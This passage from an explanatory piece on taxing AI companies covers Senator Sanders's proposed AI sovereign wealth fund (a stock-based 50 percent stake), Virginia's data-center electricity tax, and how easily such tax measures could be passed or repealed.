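Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, whose text he released in June 2026, would avoid some of these problems by taking shares instead of money. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, giving the government a 50 percent stake. The government would then receive any dividends on its shares, regardless of where a company booked its profits.

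Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* reports that it would pay out 5 percent of its value a year, or $350 billion on that estimate. This is about $1,000 per American, close to The Center Square's figure. But paying everyone $1,000 would use nearly all of the $350 billion, leaving little for education, health care and housing, which the bill is also meant to fund.

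A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. People would not own the shares themselves, so their control over the fund would depend on elections. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that Americans must be able to slow AI down. With half the shares, the commission might be able to do that if it wanted to. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. New companies would owe the tax once their sales reached the threshold, so founders would have a reason to start companies abroad. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

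Virginia's lawmakers went further in practice with a much smaller measure, a tax tied directly to the electricity that data centers use. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes it as apparently the first such tax in America. A company cannot avoid the tax by reporting its electricity use in a low-tax country such as Ireland, but it can build its next data center in another state. In Congress, Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers and infrastructure that technology companies would pay into, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax on AI with attention to data centers' energy use.

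Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate. That makes a tax on AI easier to pass than most regulation, but a later majority could repeal it the same way. That majority could also cut a yearly payment as easily as Alaska's governor did. Taking back shares that people already held in their own names would be harder, because it would mean confiscating the property of millions of voters.
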